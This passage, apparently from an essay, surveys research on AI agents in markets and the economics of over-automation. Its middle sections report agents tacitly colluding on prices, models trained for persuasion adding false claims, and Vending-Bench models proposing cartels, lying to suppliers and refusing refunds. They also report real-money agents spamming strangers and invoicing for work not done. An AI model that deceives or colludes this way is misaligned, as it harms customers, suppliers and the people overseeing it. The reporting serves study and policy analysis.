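| **What brought it about** | Falling house prices | Federal prosecutors | A second crash |

No competitor forced the correction in any of these cases by offering something safer. That counts against relying on the market alone, but the cases aren't a representative sample. People remember mortgage finance and opioid marketing because they went wrong, and they cite aviation for its unusually good record. If five of 100 profit-seeking industries did great damage, someone who studied only two of those five would find harm every time. Cases chosen this way can show how harm happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

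Comparisons within an industry avoid some of this problem. The US Community Reinvestment Act requires banks to lend in the communities where they take deposits, while meeting standards for safe banking. The Commission found that loans banks made under this law were half as likely to default as similar loans by independent lenders in the same neighbourhoods. This suggests that supervision reduced the harm, although the two kinds of lender may have differed in other ways.

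All three industries also moved more slowly than AI. Speed can help when people notice a mistake and can reverse it. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days, whereas a lender could not recall a 30-year mortgage. When the harm is hidden, speed leaves less time to find and stop it. Regulators failed to act on mortgages during four years of warnings, and they would have had even less chance to act if the same losses had built up in four months.

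Mortgage brokers pushed bad loans because they earned commissions. An AI agent does not need a bonus, but its training or instructions could reward sales in much the same way. Employees in all three industries could object to what they saw and later testify about it, whereas an automated lender might have nobody like Lindsay to tell investigators what had changed. Losing such employees would increase the danger, though perhaps less than it seems, because warnings at Countrywide and Boeing did not stop either company. If companies had to keep detailed records of what their AI systems did, those records could replace some of the lost testimony.

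AI could also make correlated failure more likely. If thousands of companies rely on a few models, an error in one could spread as widely as the error in the mortgage ratings did. A developer could in principle fix it for everyone at once, but only after someone found it.

Aviation's success may be hard to copy because it depended on learning from accidents that killed many people. That method works only when each failure is small enough for society to survive and clear enough to investigate. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, compared aviation with AI in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press article carried by ABC News (2026): "We don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." A crash kills particular people on a particular day, so it is harder to tolerate than a gradual loss of jobs or expertise, which may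 attract as little attention as bad mortgages did while house prices were rising.

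## What AI agents do when asked to maximise profit

A company can now give an AI agent a budget, control over prices and an instruction to make money. Researchers have tested how such agents behave, mostly in simulated markets but recently also with real money. Some agents harmed customers because they stopped competing with rival agents on price, and others because they competed so hard that they won business by lying.

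### How simple programs learned to keep prices high

Tacit collusion means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any explicit agreement. Suppose two shops each earn $10,000 a week at the competitive price and $15,000 at a higher one. A shop that undercuts its rival earns $22,000 for one week, but the rival then cuts its price too, and both earn $10,000 from then on. Let δ be the value a shop puts today on a dollar of next week's profit. It does better to keep the high price if:

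δ ≥ (22,000 − 15,000) / (22,000 − 10,000) ≈ 0.58

Most businesses value a dollar received next week at far more than 58 cents today. They still find tacit collusion difficult, because each has to guess what the others will do and competition law generally stops them from working it out by talking.

The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of how much profit it expects in the long run from each price, given what both sellers charged last time. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the price it charged:

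new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, so the high prices were not just a failure to learn.

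Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that this result is sensitive to how much the programs explore, how similar they are and how the market works. They ran a tournament between seven standard learning programs in a harsher market, where every customer buys from the cheaper seller. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had ended at competitive prices. Pairs that learned only from their own results were also slow, typically taking about 600,000 rounds to settle, or about 14 months at one price change a minute.

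Evidence from real markets is limited. A 2024 study of petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, cited in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station should have gained whatever its neighbours used, so the pattern suggests weaker competition. The pattern doesn't show whether the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as Calvano's did.

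Software can also raise prices by using data from competing firms. The US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it used private data from competing landlords. If two landlords send their figures to the same adviser, the adviser can recommend high rents to both.

### Language models as price-setters

Language models are trained on text about price wars and monopolies, so they can adapt much faster than a program that has to learn pricing from scratch. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language-model agent faced a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round, the agent matched the program's price. The two then split the customers, which the program counted as a sale, so it raised its price and the agent followed. By round 21 both were charging the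 highest price allowed.

Bichler and colleagues also found that the same kind of model could produce high or competitive prices depending on how a company set it up. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of past results and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds ended up near the competitive price. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history made the most difference. When agents saw full histories and rival prices, 96 to 99 per cent of their written reasoning discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they saw neither. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model decides, but prices were also higher when the agents discussed the rival more.

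A company could choose the set-up that leads to competitive prices, and it might profit from that choice. Against four standard learning programs, the agents with summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting. But if both sellers use language models, they earn more when they can see each other's prices, and in many markets any seller can look up a rival's prices online.

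Companies will also refine their agents' instructions to raise profit. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested this with two competing agents that shared a set of instructions. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read the records and rewrote the instructions. The agents priced above the competitive level even before the first rewrite. After three rewrites, their total profit had not changed significantly, but their prices were steadier and each agent's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). The new instructions also worked in markets the agents had not seen before. This evidence is modest and depends on both rivals using the same instructions, which is most likely if they buy their agents from the same supplier.

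Agents can also raise prices by producing less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), agents chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs, and the market price fell as total output rose. The agents invested close to the best amount but produced much less than competitive firms would. The same agents produced competitive results against programs that played standard competitive strategies, so incompetence is a poor explanation for their low output. The highest prices were either three times the competitive level (200 per cent above it, according to the paper's abstract) or twice that level (200 per cent of it, according to its list of findings).

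Deshpande and Jacobson also tested a remedy. They made the few largest firms choose the most profitable output given what their rivals had just produced, and prices returned to the competitive level. A regulator would find this rule harder to enforce, since it would need to know each firm's costs and demand to check compliance.

### When collusion breaks down

Most of these experiments use identical agents, which makes collusion easier. Keppo and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a simulated market. Most of their agents used DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and were told to maximise profit over either a long period (they call these agents "patient") or a short one.

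| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

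The example of the two shops explains some of these results. A short-sighted seller cares less about the price war that follows undercutting, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot tell when to start one. Keppo and colleagues suggest that Q-learning programs cannot interpret the pricing patterns that language models use to try to cooperate. Differences in ability did not help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price.

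Collusion therefore looks like a serious risk in markets where two or three sellers use similar agents, and a small risk where five or more compete. The petrol station study fits this pattern, since margins rose only where every local rival had adopted the software. If most businesses in a concentrated market relied on the same few AI suppliers, customers would lose some of the protection they get from differences between sellers.

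### Lying to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. The title alludes to a Scott Alexander essay about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two versions, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model was trained on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, which produced the results in the table, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

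| Model and task | Contests won against its untrained version | Harm measured | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama, sales** | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Llama, elections** | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Qwen, social media** | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Llama, social media** | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

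One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll in a report of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, all except Llama's disinformation on social media.

The paper's headline figures sound more alarming, partly because they are relative increases. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation, for example, is the change from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the table. Some of the headline figures also pair a gain from one training run with a harm from another. The absolute changes in sales are small, but a company that sent a million pitches would send about 3,200 more misleading ones after the training.

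Real people also preferred the trained model's product descriptions, in 56.2 per cent of 925 comparisons. But those descriptions differed from the others in many ways, so the false claims may not explain the preference. OpenAI had a similar problem when it trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval and the model became more flattering.

An agent can also learn to deceive as it rewrites its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its true skills, costs and limits. A language model playing the client saw only the agents' pitches, and another model compared the pitches with the profiles. After a session, the agent could review what had happened and revise its strategy. When Ying and colleagues allowed deception, an agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 12 per cent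 of contracts before revising its strategy and 56 per cent afterwards. It also made more false claims after the revision.

This experiment is weaker evidence about how deception begins than its title suggests. Before any revision, each of the six models made at least one false claim in at least 84 per cent of the single-pitch sessions, even without permission to deceive. Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that other strategies cannot displace, but each agent revised its strategy only once. More lying did not always raise the win rate, which in one pairing was 80 per cent when the instructions did not mention deception and 66 per cent when they allowed it. The client also had no way to check a claim, see past work or get its money back.

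Competition can make a service worse even if no agent tries to cheat. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this part of Hendrycks's argument about market selection. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different instructions and asked them to solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a profitable agent's instructions.

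In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers carried no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token of output (roughly a short word or part of one). The average agent used 309 tokens at first, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents whose instructions led to short answers survived longer. By the end, average use had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy had fallen to 10 per cent, because models make more mistakes when they write out less of their working. The agents didn't know the payment rules and got no feedback, so they could not have planned this.

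Pilgrim and colleagues chose a market that paid for wrong answers, but few customers would keep paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result is more relevant where customers can't easily judge quality, as with a long legal document or a medical summary. A company that cut its AI costs on such work might lower accuracy without noticing.

### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench tests behaviour over a much longer period. The AI testing company Andon Labs gives a model $500, a simulated vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model has to order stock, negotiate by email and set prices. Some suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the original *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), the main problem was competence. Every model had runs that went off course, for example because it forgot its orders.

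Newer models run the business well enough to raise questions about their conduct. In an "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, a 2026 legal paper, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals in February 2026. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3, and the model wrote that its "pricing coordination worked". In another game that summer, reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it, which is also how human cartels often fail.

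Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares several models released by September 2026. The balances it reports come from runs in which each model had no rivals.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | $15,515 | Never lied |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| **Claude Opus 5** | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
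| **Grok 4.7** | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the figure up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a new supplier that it paid $1.00. The new supplier matched the false price.

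The most profitable model was also the most honest, so an agent does not have to lie to do well at this task. But Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than previous Claude models and earned less. Opus 5.5, which stopped joining cartels, also earned less than Opus 5. Leaving cartels can't explain its lower balance in the table, because the models there had no rivals to collude with. The models differ in too many ways for these comparisons to show how honesty affects profit.

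Progress isn't steady within a company either. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lying to suppliers. Opus 4.8 had improved, but the next Claude model that Andon Labs reported on, Fable 5, formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Training seems able to remove a particular kind of misconduct, as it apparently did with cartels in Opus 5.5, without making a model honest in general.

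### What happened with real money

Simulated customers and suppliers can't sue, call the police or warn their friends. A model may also interpret an instruction to make as much money as possible as permission to be ruthless, especially if the scenario seems like a game. Tests with real money avoid some of these problems, and the agents in them have mostly been bad at business.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which each of seven models had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one person complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices worth more than $12,000 for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled. Misconduct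 by AI agents is therefore not limited to simulations, though outsiders noticed some of it within days.

Financial trouble may make harmful conduct by AI agents more likely. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of small firms run by agents, and many of the firms went bankrupt. They argue that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that the available tools are often harmful, including some on the dark web. The researchers decided which tools the agents could find, so the results can't show how often an agent running a real business would use harmful ones.

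Andon Labs ran a stricter test with newer models in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 businesses lost money, and the figures on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the test is weak evidence of what agents could earn in a year.

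Real customers can also take advantage of an agent. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded one that ran a shop in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). A company that lost money this way would have good reason to make its agent tougher, but the tougher agent might refuse legitimate refunds.

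Some kinds of misconduct will probably carry over to real markets more than others. An agent that emails a rival to propose a price leaves written evidence of something that is usually illegal, so companies have a strong reason to prevent it. Two agents that only watch and match each other's prices leave no such evidence, and the legal paper *Agentic Copyright* notes that courts may find it impossible to attribute intent, in the traditional sense, to an AI agent. False advertising falls between the two, because the claims are public but somebody has to check them.

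### Penalties for dishonest sellers

Online marketplaces already use ratings to discourage dishonest sellers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested whether ratings would work on AI agents. The agents wrote listings for products from real catalogues, but saw only some of each product's true features. When they were under pressure to win sales, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added were false, even though they had been instructed to be honest. Four language models, acting as buyers, then chose between an honest listing and the same listing with false features added. Each model chose the dishonest listing at least 80 per cent of the time.

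The marketplace in this simulation cannot check the products. It sees only how many customers complain, and some complaints are mistaken. Yang and colleagues lower a seller's rating by a penalty P, which depends on the complaint rate D and the seller's current rating r, from 0 to 1:

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The constant c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ, about 7.5 per cent in the tests, allows for the mistaken complaints that any honest seller receives. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty larger for highly rated sellers, because customers trust them more and are less likely to notice a lie. If 12.5 per cent of customers complain, the rate is 5 percentage points above the threshold, and a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with the lowest rating. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule but lost 9 per cent under a flat penalty without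 a threshold.

The penalty protected customers by moving sales away from dishonest agents, but on its own it barely changed how much the agents lied. Yang and colleagues therefore added a short note that appeared only after an agent's rating had fallen and prompted it to reconsider what might have caused the fall, without mentioning honesty. When the agents also kept the lesson in memory, the share of false features fell by 57 percentage points in Gemma and 62 in Llama, the two open models, which had lied the most. It fell by 17 points in GPT-4.1-mini and 34 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. A similar note that did not mention ratings or sales had almost no effect.

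These are older models, and Yang and colleagues have not tried the method in a live marketplace or against sellers who work together. But their work shows that a marketplace can make lying unprofitable even if it can't check every claim, as long as misled customers complain more often than others. That condition holds when a jacket turns out not to be waterproof, but it would not hold for tacit collusion, because a tenant whose landlord and neighbouring landlords all use the same software sees only that rents are high everywhere.

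## Whether firms replace more workers than is good for the economy

A firm that lays off staff saves their wages, but the laid-off workers have less to spend, so other firms lose sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this externality. In the model, firms replace so many workers with AI that both workers and owners end up poorer than if every firm had automated less. Whether a real economy would behave this way depends largely on who spends the money that firms save and how soon the displaced workers find other work.

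### The cost that a firm leaves to its rivals

In the model, all firms in the industry are identical. Either a person or an AI system can do each task, and each firm chooses the share α of its tasks to automate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| **w** | Wage for one task | 1 |
| **c** | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
| **s = w − c** | Saving from automating the task | 0.7 |
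| **λ** | Share of workers' income that they spend in this industry | 0.5 |
| **η** | Share of lost wages that displaced workers recover | 0.3 |
| **ℓ = λ(1 − η)w** | Sales the industry loses for each automated task | 0.35 |
| **k** | How fast the cost of fitting AI into the firm rises | 1 |
| **N** | Number of firms | 10 |

When AI replaces a worker in this example, the worker loses a wage of 1 and recovers 0.3 from a new job or benefits. The worker then has 0.7 less to spend, half of which would have gone to this industry, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. The firm that automated the task saves 0.7. Because the ten firms share the industry's sales equally, that firm loses only 0.035 in sales, and its nine rivals lose the other 0.315.

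Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task costs more to hand over. Compared with no automation at all, a firm's extra profit per task is:

gain = sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2

Here ᾱ is the average share that all the firms automate. If one firm automates another percentage point of its tasks, ᾱ rises by only 1/N of a point. The firm keeps going until the saving on the next task, minus its own small part of the lost sales, equals the cost of fitting AI to that task. This gives the competitive rate:

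(s − ℓ/N)/k = 0.7 − 0.035 = 66.5 per cent

If the firms decided together, they would count all the lost sales, and their joint profit would be highest at:

(s − ℓ)/k = 0.7 − 0.35 = 35 per cent

The over-automation gap is the difference between these two rates:

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k = 0.315, or 31.5 percentage points

Each firm gains about 0.061 per task when firms automate 35 per cent of tasks, but only 0.012 when they automate 66.5 per cent, because lost sales and the cost of automating harder tasks offset most of the saving. Workers' income, including what displaced workers recover, falls from about 0.76 per task to 0.53.

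No firm can escape this by holding back. Suppose all ten firms have agreed to automate only 35 per cent of tasks, and one automates 66.5 per cent instead. Its gain rises from 0.061 to 0.111, and each of the others loses 0.011. Automating 66.5 per cent of tasks is a dominant strategy because it is a firm's best choice whatever its rivals do, like releasing an AI product hastily in the prisoner's dilemma.

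The trap is worst when AI is only slightly cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 0.8 per task instead of 0.3, and fitting it into the firm costs nothing. A firm then saves 0.2 on each task it automates and loses only 0.035 in sales, so it automates everything. But the industry as a whole loses 0.35 in sales for each automated task, so every firm ends up 0.15 per task worse off than if none had automated. If AI costs 0.3 and is still free to fit in, firms would automate everything whether they decided separately or jointly. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that replaces workers but raises productivity only a little.

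### Why competition and better AI widen the gap

A single firm with no rivals would bear the whole loss of sales and would stop automating at 35 per cent. The gap is 17.5 percentage points with two firms, 31.5 with ten, and nearly 35 with a hundred. Competition therefore increases over-automation in this model, and five firms over-automate more than two do, whereas Keppo and colleagues found that AI agents stopped keeping prices high once about five of them competed. Letting new firms enter the industry does not help either, because with each entrant a larger part of the loss that a firm causes falls on others.

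If AI gets cheaper, s rises, and the competitive rate and the joint optimum rise by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same. If AI instead produces more per task than a person does, a firm that automates can also take customers from its rivals. Suppose AI produces 20 per cent more, and buyers from outside the industry's workforce spend 1 for each task. Firms then automate about 85 per cent of tasks instead of 66.5 per cent. When they all do so, no firm's market share changes, and the rate that would maximise their joint profit is still 35 per cent.

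### Which remedies change a firm's decision

A remedy closes the gap only if it changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. A corrective tax, which equals the cost a decision imposes on others, does this directly. In the example it is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 0.315 per automated task, exactly what the rivals lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compared it with the remedies that people propose more often. Their formulas give these results for the example:

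| Remedy | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| **None** | 31.5 |
| **Basic income for everyone** | 31.5 |
| **Tax on profits** | 31.5 |
| **Workers receive all the profits** | 28.6 |
| **Retraining that doubles η to 0.6** | 18 |
| **Agreement among nine of the ten firms** | 3.5 for the nine, 31.5 for the tenth |
| **Corrective tax** | 0 |

A basic income raises sales and living standards, but people receive the same amount whether or not a firm lays them off, so the firm still gains just as much from replacing the next worker. A tax on profits doesn't change this incentive either. If the government takes a fifth of profits, the automation rate that maximises the firm's total profit also maximises the four-fifths it keeps.

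Profit-sharing does a little better, because workers spend some of the profits in the industry. But they spend only half the money there, and the firm that shared its profits receives a tenth of that half. A firm that gives its workers $1 gets back 5 cents in sales, so none would do this voluntarily. Retraining works better because it reduces the loss of spending itself, though it closes the gap only if displaced workers recover all their lost income. If they recover more than they lost, firms automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation.

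A firm's workers can bargain for severance pay, which reduces the gap, but most of the loss that the firm doesn't count falls on rival firms, which aren't part of that negotiation. The firms would need an agreement that covers all of them, and each would gain by breaking it. They also can't easily see how much of its work a rival has automated. Some of Critch's critics hoped that AI systems could negotiate on their owners' behalf. That might make monitoring and bargaining easier, but the firms would still need an enforceable contract.

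The corrective tax raises about 0.11 per task, more than the 0.061 that firms gain from automating at the better rate, so owners benefit only if the government returns the money to them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard it as more natural to use the money to help displaced workers. In that case owners would be better off without the tax, at least until retraining reduced the loss of spending. A practical problem with any such tax is that the government would have to measure how many tasks each firm automates.

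### How much depends on the assumptions

Several simplifications make the basic model's results worse than a real economy's would be. One is that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead let owners spend half of their profits there, the gap falls only from 31.5 to 28.6 points. The money that firms pay for AI also leaves the industry in the model, and the extensions do not change this. In reality, that money becomes income for chipmakers, electricians and data centre builders, who spend much of it.

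The model assumes a single industry throughout. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that including other industries would make the problem worse, because laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. They are right about the lost wages, but a model of the whole economy would also have to track the money that firms save. Total spending falls only if the people who receive that money spend less of it than the workers did and nothing else makes up the difference.

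Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also relax the basic model's assumption that wages are fixed. If the wage falls from 1 to 0.6, AI saves a firm less and the gap narrows to about 19 points, but workers are hardly better off because their pay has fallen by 40 per cent. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) instead assumes that the workforce is fixed and wages adjust until everyone has a job, so automation moves tasks from people to machines without reducing employment. Workers in such an economy could still lose income and bargaining power, but the loss would not appear in the unemployment rate.

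The model also assumes that the share of income displaced workers recover stays fixed over time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas try different values for this share and expect it to rise as people retrain, in which case the corrective tax should shrink. In the example, the gap falls sharply, to about 11 points, if displaced workers recover 75 per cent of their income instead of 30.

Finally, the basic model leaves out the benefit of cheaper goods. AI does each task as well as a person, so firms produce as much as before, and the fall in spending lowers the price. If outside buyers spend 1 for each task, the price is about 8 per cent lower at the competitive rate than at the joint optimum. This doesn't compensate the workers, whose income is 29 per cent lower, but outside buyers get more for their money, so the finding that everyone loses applies only to the industry's workers and owners. When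 AI produces more than a person, there are also more goods to buy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare understates this gain, and do not claim that more productive AI makes society worse off overall.

They suggest testing the theory in industries with many competing firms, such as customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies. Technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits, so if an industry's profits fell during mass layoffs, the trap would be a plausible explanation. They accept that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would show, and describe their result as a weakness in the economy's structure, not a crisis already under way.

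### An automation slump and the central bank

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a working paper from Pompeu Fabra University, studies the loss of demand in a whole economy. In its model, workers spend everything they earn. The capitalists who own the machines are much richer and save a large part of their income. Machines do a share J of all tasks, and their owners receive the same share of national income, which leaves 1 − J for workers. When J rises, income moves from people who spend it to people who save much of it.

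The result depends on what the central bank does. If it keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) where it was, the capitalists' total income, J times output, ends up unchanged, so a higher J means lower output. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so output eventually falls to 0.40/0.43 of its former level, a drop of 7 per cent. Workers receive a smaller share of this reduced output, so their income falls by almost 12 per cent. Even firms that automated may sell less than before, although each had good reason to automate.

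If the central bank instead adjusts interest rates to keep everyone in work, the same automation raises output by 10 per cent in the long run. Workers lose at first, because their share of income falls immediately while firms need years to build the new machines. Eventually, workers are 4 or 5 per cent better off.

Fornaro and Wolf see two difficulties for the central bank. In the early years, keeping everyone employed requires lower real wages. Employers seldom cut pay in cash terms, so real wages fall through higher prices, and the bank has to choose between inflation and unemployment. In later years, weak spending by workers lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. If that rate falls below zero, the bank may be unable to cut far enough. Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes workers cheaper to hire and gives them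 more to spend. They stress that their figures are illustrative and that they are not predicting a slump or calling it the most likely outcome.

Both models include the same externality, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model has no central bank to replace the lost spending. An effective central bank would reduce what a firm's layoffs cost its rivals, although the new spending might go to other industries. The layoff trap is therefore more convincing as an account of a particular industry, or of an economy whose central bank can no longer boost spending, than as a general forecast.

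The recommended policies are also more similar than they seem. In the layoff trap example, paying a firm 0.315 for each task that a person does would discourage automation as much as charging it 0.315 for each task that AI does, although the subsidy would cost the government money and the tax would raise it. Fornaro and Wolf assume a subsidy too small to change which tasks firms automate, so in their model it works by supporting demand and holding down prices.

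### New work after automation

Earlier machines also took over a great deal of work without leaving most people unemployed. Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this with two opposing effects. Automation displaces people from existing tasks, and new tasks, in which people have an advantage over machines, bring them back. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), they estimated the size of both effects in the United States:

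| Period | Yearly fall in demand for labour from automation | Yearly rise from new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **1947–1987** | 0.48% | 0.47% |
| **1987–2017** | 0.70% | 0.35% |

For forty years new tasks almost exactly replaced the old ones. In the next thirty they replaced only half, leaving a shortfall of 0.35 per cent a year, or about 10 per cent over the period, before counting the extra demand for labour from a more productive economy. Even so, David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940.

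These figures are good evidence against the idea that automation must reduce employment, but weaker evidence about how quickly people recover. In a 1993 study of workers in Pennsylvania, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving staff who lost their jobs at struggling firms suffered lasting earnings losses of about 25 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite this study as evidence that displaced workers recover less than their full income. The study doesn't quite settle whether demand falls, because that depends on what workers spend in total. If a clerk never finds a job as good, but a younger person gets a well-paid job that didn't exist before, workers' total spending may hold up, which would hide the clerk's loss.

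The historical pattern could also break. A power loom could not learn to repair power looms, so people had time to master new tasks before anyone built a machine to do them. A sufficiently general AI might learn a new task as soon as it appeared. Firms could then create plenty of new work but hire few people to do it. According to a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, forecasts about AI and jobs diverge sharply because they depend on uncertain factors such as whether AI can learn new tasks this quickly, how fast it improves, and how fast it spreads through the economy.

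### Total employment and entry-level jobs

The latest US figures don't look like the automation slump Fornaro and Wolf describe, in which unemployment would rise. Employers did cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government took 78,000 jobs off its earlier figures for September and October (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). But unemployment was 4.0 per cent, down from 4.5 per cent a year before (Carbonaro, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, 2026).

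Economists disagree about what the report means. Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, emphasises the lost jobs and slowing wages. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, points out that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year, so unemployment can fall without anyone finding work. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the labour force is really shrinking and expects the job market to keep recovering. Berger's best evidence is that the share of people of prime working age with a job held steady at 80.7 per cent in November. Retirement has little effect on that share, but the share should fall if AI were pushing many people out of work. Several economists also think an ageing population and lower immigration have reduced the number of new jobs the country needs.

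AI is creating some jobs now. Rainey credits heavy investment in AI with helping manufacturing employment grow. That investment could support the labour market while it lasts, even if the AI run in the finished data centres later replaces workers.

Wages are more worrying. Average hourly pay rose by 3.0 per cent over the year, while prices rose by nearly 4 per cent, so real wages fell. Fornaro and Wolf expect falling real wages, high inflation and weak hiring in the early years of automation if the central bank tries to keep people in work. But inflation and slow wage growth have many other possible causes, and nothing in the November figures links them to AI. Carbonaro also quotes Glassdoor's chief economist, who notes that employment in insurance has fallen for 13 months in a row. Insurers have the kind of back offices that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching, though their theory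 would also require profits to fall.

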